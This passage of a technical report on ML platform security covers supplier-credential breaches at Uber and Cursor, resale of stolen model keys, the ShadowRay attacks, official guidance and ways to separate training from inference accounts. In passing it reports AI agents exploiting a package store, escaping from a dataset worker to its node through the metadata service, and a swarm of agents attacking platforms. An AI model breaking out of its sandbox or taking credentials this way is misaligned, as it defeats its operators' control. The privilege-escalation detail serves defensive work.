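In the Uber breach, the intruder used a credential to get from one company's systems to another's. In a notice posted in California, Uber blamed compromised credentials at a service provider, according to *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026). TechCrunch identified the provider as Fireworks, and *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Uber has confirmed the connection.

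Uber had built a cloud environment specifically for this supplier. The intruder logged in with the supplier's valid credentials and read drivers' licence data without triggering any of Uber's alerts. The separate environment may have protected Uber's other systems, but it couldn't protect the data Uber had put in it.

The dates in David's timeline suggest that a faster warning might have helped. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, the intruder accessed Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard from its supplier on 9 October and cut the connections. A company that gives a supplier a key depends on that supplier to say when to revoke it, unless the company's own monitoring detects a problem first.

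The number of people affected is known mainly from press counts. Bot Mutiny found about 7,870 in notices from three states. A few days later, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) put the total at more than 149,000.

### From a shared bucket to Cursor's users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the clearest account of how one supplier's key can give an intruder access to many other systems. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of coding-session records, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the intruder obtained this key and copied data from the bucket.

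The bucket was read-only, so the intruder couldn't use it to tamper with training data. But a few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and these opened other systems:

| What the intruder used | What it gave access to | What would have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| the key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | records of coding sessions | accepting the key only from Fireworks' network |
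| credentials left in those records | business tools, archived source code and customer support emails | removing credentials before sharing the records |
| a credential found in an internal system's data | the cache that supplies editor extensions | checking cached files against the originals |

On 29 October, the intruder put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache. They were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received them. The original marketplace never contained the malicious version, so a check there would have found nothing wrong. Checking a model registry would likewise miss tampering if endpoints load models from an unprotected cached copy.

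A permissions table for the bucket would have listed only the right to read old training records, not the systems accessible with the leftover credentials.

One separation at Cursor seems to have worked. The company ships its editor from a different code-hosting system, which the intruder never accessed, and no keys for signing releases leaked. The intruder could tamper with an extension that Cursor's users downloaded but not with Cursor itself. Cursor has since moved its inference away from Fireworks, deactivated the key, searched its repositories for stored secrets and restricted where suppliers' credentials work.

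David notes that no public statement confirms that the same intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion. Cursor blames Fireworks for exposing its key but doesn't say in which incident.

Fireworks isn't the only supplier whose keys caused trouble. In November, Barracuda, a security company, lost control of part of its cloud environment for almost two days. It traced the intrusion to an access key it had issued to an AI supplier, which *Hackers accessed Barracuda's cloud* (Cimpanu, 2026) doesn't name.

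The risk calculation for the example platform can include such a supplier. In design C, which has separate accounts and signed, code-free model files, the yearly chance that an intruder reaches customer data was 3.0%. Suppose the bank also gives a supplier a key to that data, and the supplier's chance of a breach is 4%, an invented figure. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96) = 6.9%. Better separation inside the bank can reduce only the bank's own 3.0% risk.

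### Reselling access to models

The intruders had reason to look for AI keys. Using a large model costs money, so a key that bills someone else is easy to sell. In what security companies call LLMjacking, the thief uses a stolen key to sell cheap access to a model through an unofficial service.

In some cases the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off access, according to figures Greig reports from Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the stolen access to others who resell it. The loss figures come from incidents serious enough for a company to call in investigators, so they don't represent the typical loss.

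Wiz observed how two companies' keys were used after a breach at one of their suppliers. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) doesn't name the supplier or the companies. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For the next few days each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

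The thieves began using one key heavily after four days. Over 30 hours they made about 800,000 requests through Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several companies, and about 90% succeeded. The key's policy let them spread requests across AWS regions worldwide, so AWS's rate limits blocked only about 6%.

The key belonged to the customer, and its permissions were broader than necessary in at least one respect. If the supplier needed only one region, a regional restriction would have made the rate limits more effective. The supplier's own machines had previously used the key heavily, but the first test came from a home internet address, so a rule limiting the key to the supplier's network would have blocked that test. That rule would not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the supplier, where the unauthorised workload at Fireworks ran.

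During the four-day quiet period, the customer could also have replaced a static key, which would have made the old key worthless to a buyer.

### Other breaches in October and November

By 30 October, nine AI developer platforms, including Fireworks, had disclosed incidents that month. Read and McCarthy added three more by 3 November. The table below compares some of them, using information public in the first days of November and later details from Fireworks.

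| Company | Reported entry point | Stored secrets | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, 6 October | misused internal credentials | customers' keys and tokens in evaluation jobs | exposure of customer secrets |
| Fireworks, 24 October | cloud provider hosting development machines | not listed separately | further exposure of customer data |
| Lightning AI | access to credentials | extent not given | few details |
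| Railway | gain in permissions in the build system | customers' environment variables | alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency |
| NVIDIA Brev | not disclosed | possibly keys for logging in to customers' virtual machines | 16 days of unauthorised activity, with no misuse found |
| Northflank | not given | extent not given | few details |

The details for Brev, NVIDIA's service for renting GPU machines, come from a Tom's Hardware report. The Railway theft is an allegation on social media, and Read and McCarthy present it as one.

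According to Read and McCarthy, all the public reports described intruders searching for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. The chief technology officer of Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers, disclosed the same kind of breach on 1 November. Allam (2026) says in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker used an exploit, since blocked, to access the environment variables of some customer organisations.

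The entry points varied much more. Warp blamed an outside supplier, OpenCode blamed a legacy system, and Zeabur, Fireworks and Lightning AI blamed access to credentials. Zeabur later announced that it would close because of its breach. Wiz found no single flaw or shared piece of software behind the attacks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects the breaches to the theft of AI access tokens and to attackers' use of AI tools. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an attack by a swarm of AI agents.

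These reports are good evidence that intruders target the secrets hosting companies store and soon use the keys they steal, but weaker evidence of what separation would have prevented. The companies wrote most of the accounts themselves, often before their investigations had finished, and have reasons to stress a supplier's role or describe the damage narrowly. State law requires legal notices such as Uber's, but these cover the people affected more than the permissions involved.

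Disclosed breaches are also a biased sample. If an intruder takes over a training job and finds no useful credentials there, the company may not have to disclose the breach. Cursor mentioned its separate release system only because the intruder had succeeded elsewhere. Counting disclosed breaches therefore can't show how often good separation works, or whether platforms that mix training and inference are breached more often than those that separate them.

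### ShadowRay

An earlier series of attacks had more to do with how organisations set up their training and inference systems. In March 2024, the security company Oligo described a campaign against clusters running the Ray library. Oligo called it ShadowRay and found that it had begun by September 2023.

Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a login. Anyone who could connect to it could run code on the cluster, and some organisations had left it open to the internet. Intruders used the clusters' processors to mine cryptocurrency and found database passwords and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face.

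Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because it had designed Ray to run inside a trusted network. The cloud providers defended their defaults with a similar argument. Relying on a trusted network is reasonable for a private cluster but does not protect a customer who exposes one by mistake. Ray can run both training and inference, so an organisation that used one exposed cluster for both could lose control of both.

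In November 2025, Oligo reported a second wave of attacks that exploited the same weakness. This time the attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others, building a network of machines that mined cryptocurrency. In both waves, blocking internet access to the job interface would have stopped outsiders from getting in through it. A login requirement would also have protected the interface from intruders already inside the network.

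## What official guidance asks for and what surveys of real configurations find

Official guidance mostly supports separating training from inference, but the most specific advice, to give them different identities, comes from an unfinished, non-binding US draft. Surveys of cloud configurations find that risky default settings are common on notebooks, but their headline figures don't cover whether training jobs and inference endpoints share an identity.

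### Separate identities and separate environments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays, which select controls for one kind of system and explain how to apply them. In a January draft, NIST (2026) suggests that organisations consider assigning "unique, non-shared identities" to training pipelines, inference services and the programs that monitor models. It also wants organisations to restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. On the example platform, designs B and C follow the advice on identities, but design A does not, because it uses one shared account.

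The suggestion is weak because NIST put it in the explanatory discussion of its least-privilege control and left the control's requirement unchanged. NIST also asks organisations only to consider separate identities, so an auditor could probably accept a shared account if the organisation had recorded a reason.

This overlay covers predictive AI, such as the bank's fraud model, and NIST plans other volumes for generative AI, agents and AI developers. It meant to publish the first volumes for comment by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. But on 20 October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline. (The project took its new name that day, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

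Another NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), draws its boundaries differently. It divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and places data preparation, training and inference in the computing zone. The three don't have to share machines or accounts, but an organisation that defended only the borders between zones would leave training and inference unprotected from each other.

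The European standards body ETSI uses firmer language. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that ensure separation and least privilege. It allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. Both provisions use "shall", which ETSI uses for requirements, rather than "should", which it uses for recommendations.

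ETSI leaves the choice of controls to the developer, so separate accounts, clusters or networks could all count. Its data rule concerns where the data is, not who has permission to read it. A serving container that can read the training bucket, as AWS's basic policies allow, might not break the rule until something copied the data into the serving environment. The rule is also awkward for a bank that retrains its model on recent payments, because the same records are both live customer data and training data.

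ETSI's document is a standard, not a law. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no related directive or regulation. The deadline of 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones applied to national standards bodies, not to companies. In practice, a company has to meet the requirements if it claims to follow the standard or accepts them in a contract. ETSI also has guidance that outside assessors can use to assess conformity.

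### Advice for organisations that run other people's models

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is joint advice from seven security agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it for organisations that run models somebody else developed, so it mainly covers inference systems.

The agencies recommend running models inside "hardened containers or virtual machines" and limiting network traffic to an approved list. They advise organisations to encrypt weights, keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) and "aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. They also recommend requiring two people for access to the weights.

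They also advise staff to inspect a new model in a secure development zone before considering it for tuning, training or deployment, rather than running it in the organisation's main environment straight away. Inspection at this stage can stop a poisoned base model from reaching the training job, whereas a check at release would come too late.

The agencies treat containers and virtual machines as alternatives, but later container escapes through NVIDIA's toolkit make a virtual machine the safer choice for an untrusted model. The advice is not binding, and the agencies expect organisations to adapt it to the threats they face.

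### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, describes five security levels for companies that develop the most capable models. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at such companies. The report defines each level by the attackers a system could probably stop, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

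| Level | Attackers | Measures that affect separation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | least privilege, with the weights open only to relevant groups of staff |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | weights only on servers, and frequent removal of unnecessary permissions |
| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | a few central weight stores, on machines with no less secure uses |
| SL4 | leading state-backed groups in most of their ordinary operations | isolated weight storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
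| SL5 | the most capable states in their top-priority operations | weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The SL3 measures come closest to separating training from inference. A company may keep separate copies of the weights for training, research and production, but employees can't make more copies for themselves. Machines that store weights or their encryption keys can't also run less secure applications. A company at SL3 couldn't put its production model on the same machine as data scientists' notebooks, though it could apparently run training and inference on one machine if both were equally secure.

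SL3 also restricts what authorised people can do with the weights. Researchers often need to run their own code on a model, so RAND suggests letting them do this on a server that limits how much data comes out. Its suggested ceiling on total output is 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. RAND gives the example of a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, which could release about 3.5 gigabytes a year and so would stay under that ceiling.

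RAND's other example gives each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 83 years to copy the model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may work well, so it recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their real size. On that assumption, the intruder would need only two months. Individual quotas protect the model only while the accounts stay separate, so a company that shares credentials between researchers also needs a limit on the total.

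RAND calls its levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run code with limited output and 20 to make copies, while some experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have any access.

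The levels address theft of weights, not tampering, so a company could do well on RAND's measures for weight storage and still let a malicious model pass from training to production. Research methods also need different protection from weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), valuable know-how is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's memories, so a company can't isolate it in one place as it can with weights.

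Other groups are turning the levels into formal standards. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and an SL5 Task Force overlay for SL5 at a July workshop on data-centre security.

### What AI companies promise

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published voluntary policies that call for stronger safeguards on more capable models. RAND found in 2024 that such frameworks treated security as essential but did not yet include concrete plans for it, and offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

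Outsiders can't tell from a policy what a company has built. In *Security*, a 2025 talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some of the most advanced might have started on SL4. The estimate may be well informed, but the speaker said that none of this was public, so nobody outside the companies can check it.

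OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident is better evidence about one company. Many of its research workloads had shared a credential, the kind of sharing that NIST's draft discourages. This became public only because OpenAI's agents had exploited the package store behind the credential.

### Surveys by a security company

Tenable, which sells software that finds weaknesses in cloud systems, published figures on how organisations configure their ML services in *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments*. Its main finding was that 77% of organisations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, Google's notebook service, had at least one notebook running as the default service account for virtual machines.

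If this account still has its default Editor role, an intruder in the notebook can change much of the project, including any training jobs and endpoints. Tenable compares this to the block-stacking game Jenga because the notebook service is built on top of Google's virtual machines and inherits their risky default.

Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 91% of organisations that had set up Amazon SageMaker had at least one notebook with root access to its machine. SageMaker grants root access by default. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) gives the unrounded figure as 90.5%. For Amazon Bedrock, Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* reports that 14% of organisations did not explicitly block public access to at least one storage bucket of training data, and 5% had at least one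 bucket with overly broad permissions.

The SageMaker percentage is the highest but the least informative about separation. Root access lets an intruder alter the machine or disable its monitoring, but it adds nothing to the permissions of the notebook's role, which any program on the machine can normally use anyway. On the example platform, root access to the notebook wouldn't by itself let an intruder reach any more of the six resources. The Google figure is more useful because it concerns the account itself. The Bedrock figure doesn't establish that the buckets are public, since a bucket without an explicit block may still be private.

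All these figures count organisations with at least one risky item, which makes large organisations look worse. Suppose every organisation had ten notebooks, each with the same independent chance p of using the default account. The chance that an organisation has at least one such notebook is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 77% when p is only about 14%. With 50 notebooks, p would be about 3%, and with one notebook, 77%. Real notebooks aren't independent, because one team often sets them up in the same way, so these values only illustrate the range. The 77% could come from organisations that rely on the default account everywhere, or from organisations that each forgot about one old test notebook.

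Given how many organisations have at least one notebook with the default account, many customers are probably accepting that account without having chosen it. That would weaken the providers' argument that customers choose which identity a job uses.

### Samples drawn from customers

Surveys like these usually cover organisations that have bought or tried the vendor's product. These customers may be more careful than average, since they pay for security tools, but they may also have bought the product because they already had problems. We can't tell which effect is larger, and a larger sample of customers wouldn't remove either. Surveys of cloud accounts are also likely to miss organisations that run ML on their own hardware.

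Tenable also decides what counts as risky and which results to publish. Like the companies behind many of the staged attacks, it has a reason to stress the danger. That doesn't make its count wrong, but it is a reason to check exactly what Tenable counted.

Comparisons within one sample are more reliable, because the same customers are on both sides. Bushell-Embling (2025), in *Cloud AI workloads exposing enterprises to risk*, reports on a later Tenable survey in which 70% of AI workloads had at least one unpatched critical vulnerability, compared with 50% of other workloads. The difference could be because AI workloads include more third-party software. These figures concern unpatched software rather than permissions, but they fit the view that training systems are a likely place for an intruder to start.

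The later survey also gives 77% for the notebooks, but this agreement adds little confidence because the same company published both figures, possibly from the same data.

### A measurement of public apps

In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of customer samples by studying public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. Each app combines a model with software for using it in a browser, and some apps also train models. Several of the researchers work for the security company QI-ANXIN, but the apps don't come from its customers.

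A program called Insightor collected the source code, container images and descriptions of 972,546 apps between September 2024 and December 2025. It then searched the apps for known weaknesses and traced how data moved through their code.

| What Insightor flagged | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| outdated toolkits with known flaws that let attackers run code | 139,475 | 14.3% |
| possible flaws that let a user's input run as code | 1,442 | 0.15% |
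| possible credential leaks despite following official instructions | 936 | 0.10% |
| hidden backdoors | 27 | 0.003% |

The 936 apps are the most relevant to how organisations store secrets, because their developers had used the sites' recommended method of keeping credentials out of the source code. But the apps could still write those credentials to logs that anyone could read. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many of the leaks, though the full count includes unconfirmed cases. Gu and colleagues found thousands of leaking apps when they included other causes, such as credentials written directly into the code.

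The 0.1% and 77% figures are not directly comparable, because Gu and colleagues counted individual apps, while Tenable counted organisations with at least one risky notebook. Many public apps are simple demonstrations with no secrets to leak, so the share of apps affected could be higher among companies' private apps.

The researchers also found that some access tokens still worked after the permission they represented had ended. When a Hugging Face app changed owner, the site didn't cancel tokens issued earlier, so an attacker could create tokens before the change and use them afterward. A survey of token lifetimes alone would miss this problem.

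To test isolation, the team deployed a private app on each site and used it to run commands. They looked for network connections to other apps, exposed service-account tokens and unsafe access to the node's storage. They found no such failures between apps. The result is encouraging after Wiz's 2024 findings at Replicate and Hugging Face, but the test did not cover the dataset workers where the July 2026 intrusion began.

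There was less separation inside each app. Requests from different users could share a container and its logs, and the sites left developers to delete temporary files between sessions. An attacker who took over a shared app could therefore target the people who used it next. Separate service accounts for training and inference don't help here, because all these users are on the inference side.

### Where the guidance and the measurements meet

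The surveys measure some of what the guidance asks for, but usually only indirectly.

| What the guidance asks for | Status | Nearest measurement | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| different identities for training and inference (NIST) | discussion draft | notebooks with Google's default account | whether training jobs and endpoints share an account |
| private training data only in training and development environments (ETSI) | voluntary standard | training buckets without an explicit block on public access | whether production holds or can read the data |
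| models in hardened containers or virtual machines (NSA) | advice | tests of isolation between public apps | isolation on companies' private platforms |
| a few central weight stores with restricted access (RAND) | research report | one speaker's estimate of companies' levels | how many copies exist and who can read them |

None of these figures covers static keys that never expire or ML servers that are open to the internet. The most important missing figure is how many organisations share one account between training and inference, because shared accounts made the biggest difference in the risk calculation for the example platform. If most organisations share one, they should separate the accounts first; otherwise, they would gain more from signing model files and strengthening isolation.

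A surveyor with access to the accounts could measure this without much difficulty by checking, for each endpoint, whether any training job runs under the same identity and whether that identity can read training data or write models. Both checks are needed because two accounts with the same broad permissions give little separation. The surveyor should report the share of endpoints as well as the share of organisations, so that one forgotten test system doesn't decide the result.

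Outsiders can't use public information to survey how companies separate training and inference privileges, because a company's service accounts are normally visible only to the company and its suppliers. Security vendors could survey their customers' configurations. Google, AWS and Microsoft could survey those of everyone who uses their managed services, which would avoid the bias of a vendor's customer list, but they would be reporting on the effects of their own defaults.

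## Separate service accounts and short-lived credentials

Many AWS customers have run training and inference under a single role, although AWS hasn't said how many. *Permissions management*, a guide that AWS now labels historical, describes customers who choose one role for training, data processing and model hosting because it is an easy way to start. That role often has the broadest permissions on the platform, and customers often split it later, especially for production jobs.

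A program can often use one account to get the permissions of another, so creating several accounts isn't enough. The bank also has to decide what each account may do, how programs prove which account they may use, and who may assign accounts to jobs.

### Accounts for the four components

The table below gives each component of the example platform its own account. For each account, it lists read access, write access, and the access the bank should explicitly deny.

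| Component | May read | May write | May run or change | Explicitly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | training data | its own working files | start approved training code under the training job's account | deploying, writing to the registry, reading customer data |
| Training job | training data | candidate models | nothing outside the job | deploying, changing approved models, reading customer data or inference logs |
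| Release job | approved models | nothing in storage | deploy an approved model under the endpoint's account | reading training or customer data, changing access policies |
| Inference endpoint | approved models, customer data | inference logs | nothing outside the endpoint | reading training data, writing to the registry, deploying |

The endpoint can write logs but not read them, so an intruder there can't look up old requests but could still add false entries. Google's cloud storage has a role that lets a program add files without reading existing ones.

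The denials matter because an account has the combined permissions of all its roles. A training job that can't deploy now may gain that right later if somebody gives its account a broad role over the whole project. On AWS and Google Cloud, an explicit denial overrides such a grant. But it covers only what the account does itself, so the training job could still get another program to deploy for it.

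Some platform features don't fit the table. SageMaker's AutoML feature builds and compares models automatically, and AWS's minimum policy for it allows creating and deleting endpoints, reading and writing storage, and assigning roles to SageMaker jobs. A bank that wants this feature should run it in a cloud account with no production endpoints.

People need separate roles too. In AWS's design, a data scientist's role mainly lets them open the notebook service, and the notebook's role determines what code in the notebook can do. In production, a scheduler starts training under a pipeline role, and data scientists have little or no access through notebooks.

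### Replacing the provider's default accounts

On a managed platform, the customer also has to configure the platform to use these accounts. Google's Agent Platform lets a customer choose an account when starting a training job or deploying a custom model. The job or model then uses that account instead of the default, so an attacker who hijacks a training job doesn't get the broad permissions of Google's default service agent.

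Google Cloud allows 20 customer-supplied accounts per project, region and service, so a bank with 21 endpoints in one region would have to let two of them share an account or open another project. Even when a customer supplies an account, the platform still fetches software images under its own.

Before an inference endpoint can use a customer's service account, the customer must make the platform's main service agent an administrator of that account. According to Google Cloud, this role gives full control of the account, including the ability to grant oneself the right to act as it. An intruder with the service agent's credentials could therefore act as the endpoint, even if the customer had carefully narrowed the endpoint's permissions. Custom training code runs under a different service agent by default, so hijacking a training job doesn't automatically give an intruder this ability.

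One workflow may also use several accounts. In Google Cloud's automated workflow for tabular data, the pipeline and its data-processing workers both run as the default account for virtual machines unless the customer replaces it for each. Replacing only the pipeline's account would leave the workers on the default.

### From proof of identity to a temporary token

A program shouldn't need a stored key to use its account. Cloud providers can instead accept proof of where the program is running and give it a temporary token in return. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes the exchange on GKE, Google's managed version of Kubernetes:

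1. The program asks the metadata service for an access token.
2. A special metadata server on the node intercepts the request and asks Kubernetes for a signed token that identifies the program's Kubernetes service account.
3. The metadata server sends the signed token to Google's token service, which returns a short-lived access token for the same identity.
4. The program presents the access token to a storage bucket or another service, which allows only what the bank has granted to that identity.

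The training job and the endpoint get different tokens even if they run on the same node, because Kubernetes identifies the program rather than the machine. The bank can also attach conditions to a grant, such as an expiry date.

Google identifies a program by its project, namespace and Kubernetes service account, but not by its cluster. Suppose the bank has a training cluster and a production cluster in one project, and both have a namespace called "fraud" and an account called "model". Google treats the two accounts as the same identity, so giving the production endpoint access to customer data also gives the training job access. Using different names fixes this only if nobody in the training cluster can create a namespace with the production name. Putting the clusters in separate projects is safer, and adding a condition to the grant that names the cluster also works.

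SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs across several clouds and an organisation's own machines. In its main implementation, SPIRE, an agent on each node checks a program's attributes, such as its Kubernetes service account, against a list of registered programs. If they match an entry, the program receives an identity document, either a certificate with a private key or a signed token.

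Some outside services also accept cloud identities. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains how a program can exchange a Google-signed identity token for a short-lived token to use Claude. The program then has no static API key in its environment variables, where intruders looked for AI keys in October 2026.

### Limiting where a token works

Google's access tokens are bearer tokens, so any program that holds one can use it, by default from any location. An organisation can add a network perimeter that accepts requests only from chosen projects or addresses. It can also limit a token to particular storage resources before passing it to another program.

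Another safeguard is to name the token's audience, the service that should accept it. If the training data store and the model registry each check for their own name, an intruder who steals a token on its way to the data store can't use it at the registry. SPIFFE requires its tokens to name at least one audience. Naming only one is safest, because if a token names both services, an intruder in either could use it at the other.

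A thief can still use a stolen token at the service named as its audience, so SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible. With a certificate, the program proves that it holds the private key without sending it, and someone who intercepts the connection gets nothing reusable. An intruder inside the program could still copy the key.

### Blocking the metadata service

The metadata service undermines separate service accounts if it gives a program the node's credentials instead of the program's own. The agents at Hugging Face used this to get from a dataset worker to its node.

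On GKE, the metadata server that handles token requests also blocks this route. Without that server, workloads have full access to the node's metadata service by default, according to a Tenable check based on version 1.3.0 of an industry security benchmark. The service's data includes the credentials of the program that manages the node.

The block doesn't apply to workloads that use the node's own network connection, so the cluster's admission rules should prevent ordinary training jobs from using it. Google's logging and monitoring programs still use the node's account, so the bank can't remove all of that account's permissions, but it should keep them few.

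On an ordinary virtual machine, the firewall can restrict the metadata address to chosen users. A bank could run downloaded code as a user without access to that address, and have a small separate program fetch the training data. This protection fails if an intruder gains administrator rights, because an administrator can change the firewall.

Google Cloud also recommends a token broker, a program that has permission to create tokens and gives each part of an application only the ones it needs. A training job could get a token for the data set while it loads the data and none afterward. The broker resembles OpenSSH's monitor and needs similar protection because it can issue tokens for every account it serves.

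### Secrets from a vault

Older databases and many outside services accept only a password or key. A vault stores these secrets centrally and releases each one to the programs allowed to use it. Some vaults can also create a new database password for each job and cancel it when the job ends.

*AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García and colleagues, 2025) describes a European research platform that trains and serves models on machines in several countries. The platform keeps storage tokens and other secrets in HashiCorp's Vault and adds them to a job at launch, so that its infrastructure never handles them as plain text. For example, a job automatically receives its password for the experiment-tracking server, so researchers have no reason to paste it into a notebook.

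Users set a secret's lifetime when they create it and can revoke it at any time. This is useful in federated learning, where several institutions train one model without pooling their data. If one participant's weights diverge sharply from the others', a possible sign of poisoning, the operator can revoke that participant's token without affecting the rest.

The platform doesn't force users to replace their secrets, so a long-lived password can remain in the vault for years. The vault also can't protect a secret after delivering it, so malicious code in a training job can read any secret that job received. The bank still has to decide which jobs should receive which secrets.

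### Separate cloud accounts and permission ceilings

A cloud account is a larger division than a service account and contains its own machines, storage and roles. Putting training and production in separate AWS accounts adds a barrier, because AWS lets a user assign a role only to a service in the same account. An intruder who can assign every role in the training account still can't give the production endpoint's role to a training job unless someone has deliberately linked the two accounts.

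An organisation can also limit the permissions available in an account. AWS does this with service control policies, which grant no permissions themselves but restrict what anyone in the account can do, including its administrators. One AWS example blocks new notebook environments unless their traffic stays on the customer's private network. The bank could forbid the training account from creating endpoints, so that carelessly granting that permission there would have no effect.

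Google Cloud has comparable rules for whole organisations. One stops users from creating static service-account keys, and another stops default service accounts from automatically receiving the Editor role. The second rule doesn't remove the role from accounts that already have it, so an organisation that turns it on today must still find and correct its older projects.

### Permissions that undo the separation

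Some permissions look administrative but let their holder use other accounts.

| Permission | How it defeats separate accounts | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| assign an account to a job | an intruder starts a job under the endpoint's account | list the exact accounts each user or program may assign |
| impersonate an account | the holder requests that account's tokens directly | grant it for single accounts, not a whole project |
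| change access policies | the holder grants itself any other permission | keep it away from release and training jobs |
| edit a pipeline | the new code runs under the pipeline's account | protect the pipeline as strictly as production |
| control a shared build system | one change can reach both training and production | use separate builds and accounts for each side |

AWS calls the first permission PassRole. The AWS documentation gives the example of a user, Alice, who is not allowed to access any storage. If Alice can assign a role with storage access to a service, the service can use the storage on her behalf.

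The risk is greater on SageMaker because every execution role has the same standard trust policy, which lets SageMaker use the role for either training or inference. Even the tightened version of AWS's sample notebook policy lets the notebook pass any of these roles, though only to SageMaker. An intruder in the notebook could therefore start a training job under the endpoint's role and read customer data. Elsewhere, AWS advises that "in most cases" users should not be able to pass any role they choose, because they could escalate their privileges. The bank should replace the wildcard in the sample policy with the name of the training role.

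Misuse is also easy to miss. AWS records no separate event when someone assigns a role to a job, so investigators have to check the job's record. *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, from detection.fyi, contains a rule for detecting misuse, but new team members can also trigger it the first time they start a job.

Google Cloud's equivalent is the right to attach a service account to a resource. Some older configurations, including some for its workflow service, Cloud Composer, did not check for this right. Customers can enforce the check with an organisation-wide rule.

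Impersonation is more direct, because someone with the right to impersonate a service account can request tokens for it without starting a job. Someone granted this right over a whole project can act as every service account in it. These rights can also chain across projects, so Google Cloud offers a tool that flags accounts in one project that can impersonate accounts in another.

The build system needs particular care because it supplies software for both training and inference. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* warns that a deployment pipeline can become a confused deputy because it runs under its own account, regardless of who wrote the code. An intruder who can't deploy code directly may still be able to do so through the pipeline by changing a package or software image it uses. Google Cloud recommends a separate account for each pipeline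 and advises against attaching a powerful account to build machines that several pipelines share.

Container images can connect training and inference even without a shared pipeline. The broader of AWS's two sample notebook policies lets the notebook upload and delete images in every repository in the account. If the endpoint takes its image from one of these repositories, an intruder in the notebook can replace the endpoint's software without changing a model file. The tighter policy removes this permission.

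### How much a short lifetime helps

A thief can use a 90-day key for up to 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token. SecureW2's *Workload Identity* gives SPIFFE's default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens, and the key could be used for up to 25,920 times as long as a five-minute token.

These ratios apply to an intruder who copies one credential and leaves. An intruder who stays can collect each new token as the platform issues it, and can keep using the last one after losing access to the machine, until it expires. Access therefore lasts at most the length of the stay plus one credential lifetime.

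| Length of the intruder's stay | Maximum access with one-hour tokens | Maximum access with 90-day keys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a moment | 1 hour | 2,160 hours | 2,160 |
| 1 day | 25 hours | 2,184 hours | 87 |
| 5 days | 121 hours | 2,280 hours | 19 |
| 90 days | 2,161 hours | 4,320 hours | 2 |

The figures apply only if nobody revokes the credentials. If the bank notices after one day that a key has been stolen and revokes it, the thief has had 24 hours of use instead of 2,160. Short lifetimes help most when an organisation is slow to notice a theft but quick to remove the intruder from its machines.

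Short credential lifetimes can disrupt thieves who sell stolen keys. In the case Wiz studied, a one-hour token might have passed the thieves' first test but would have expired long before the heavy use began. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, stayed inside the cluster and requested new tokens as needed.

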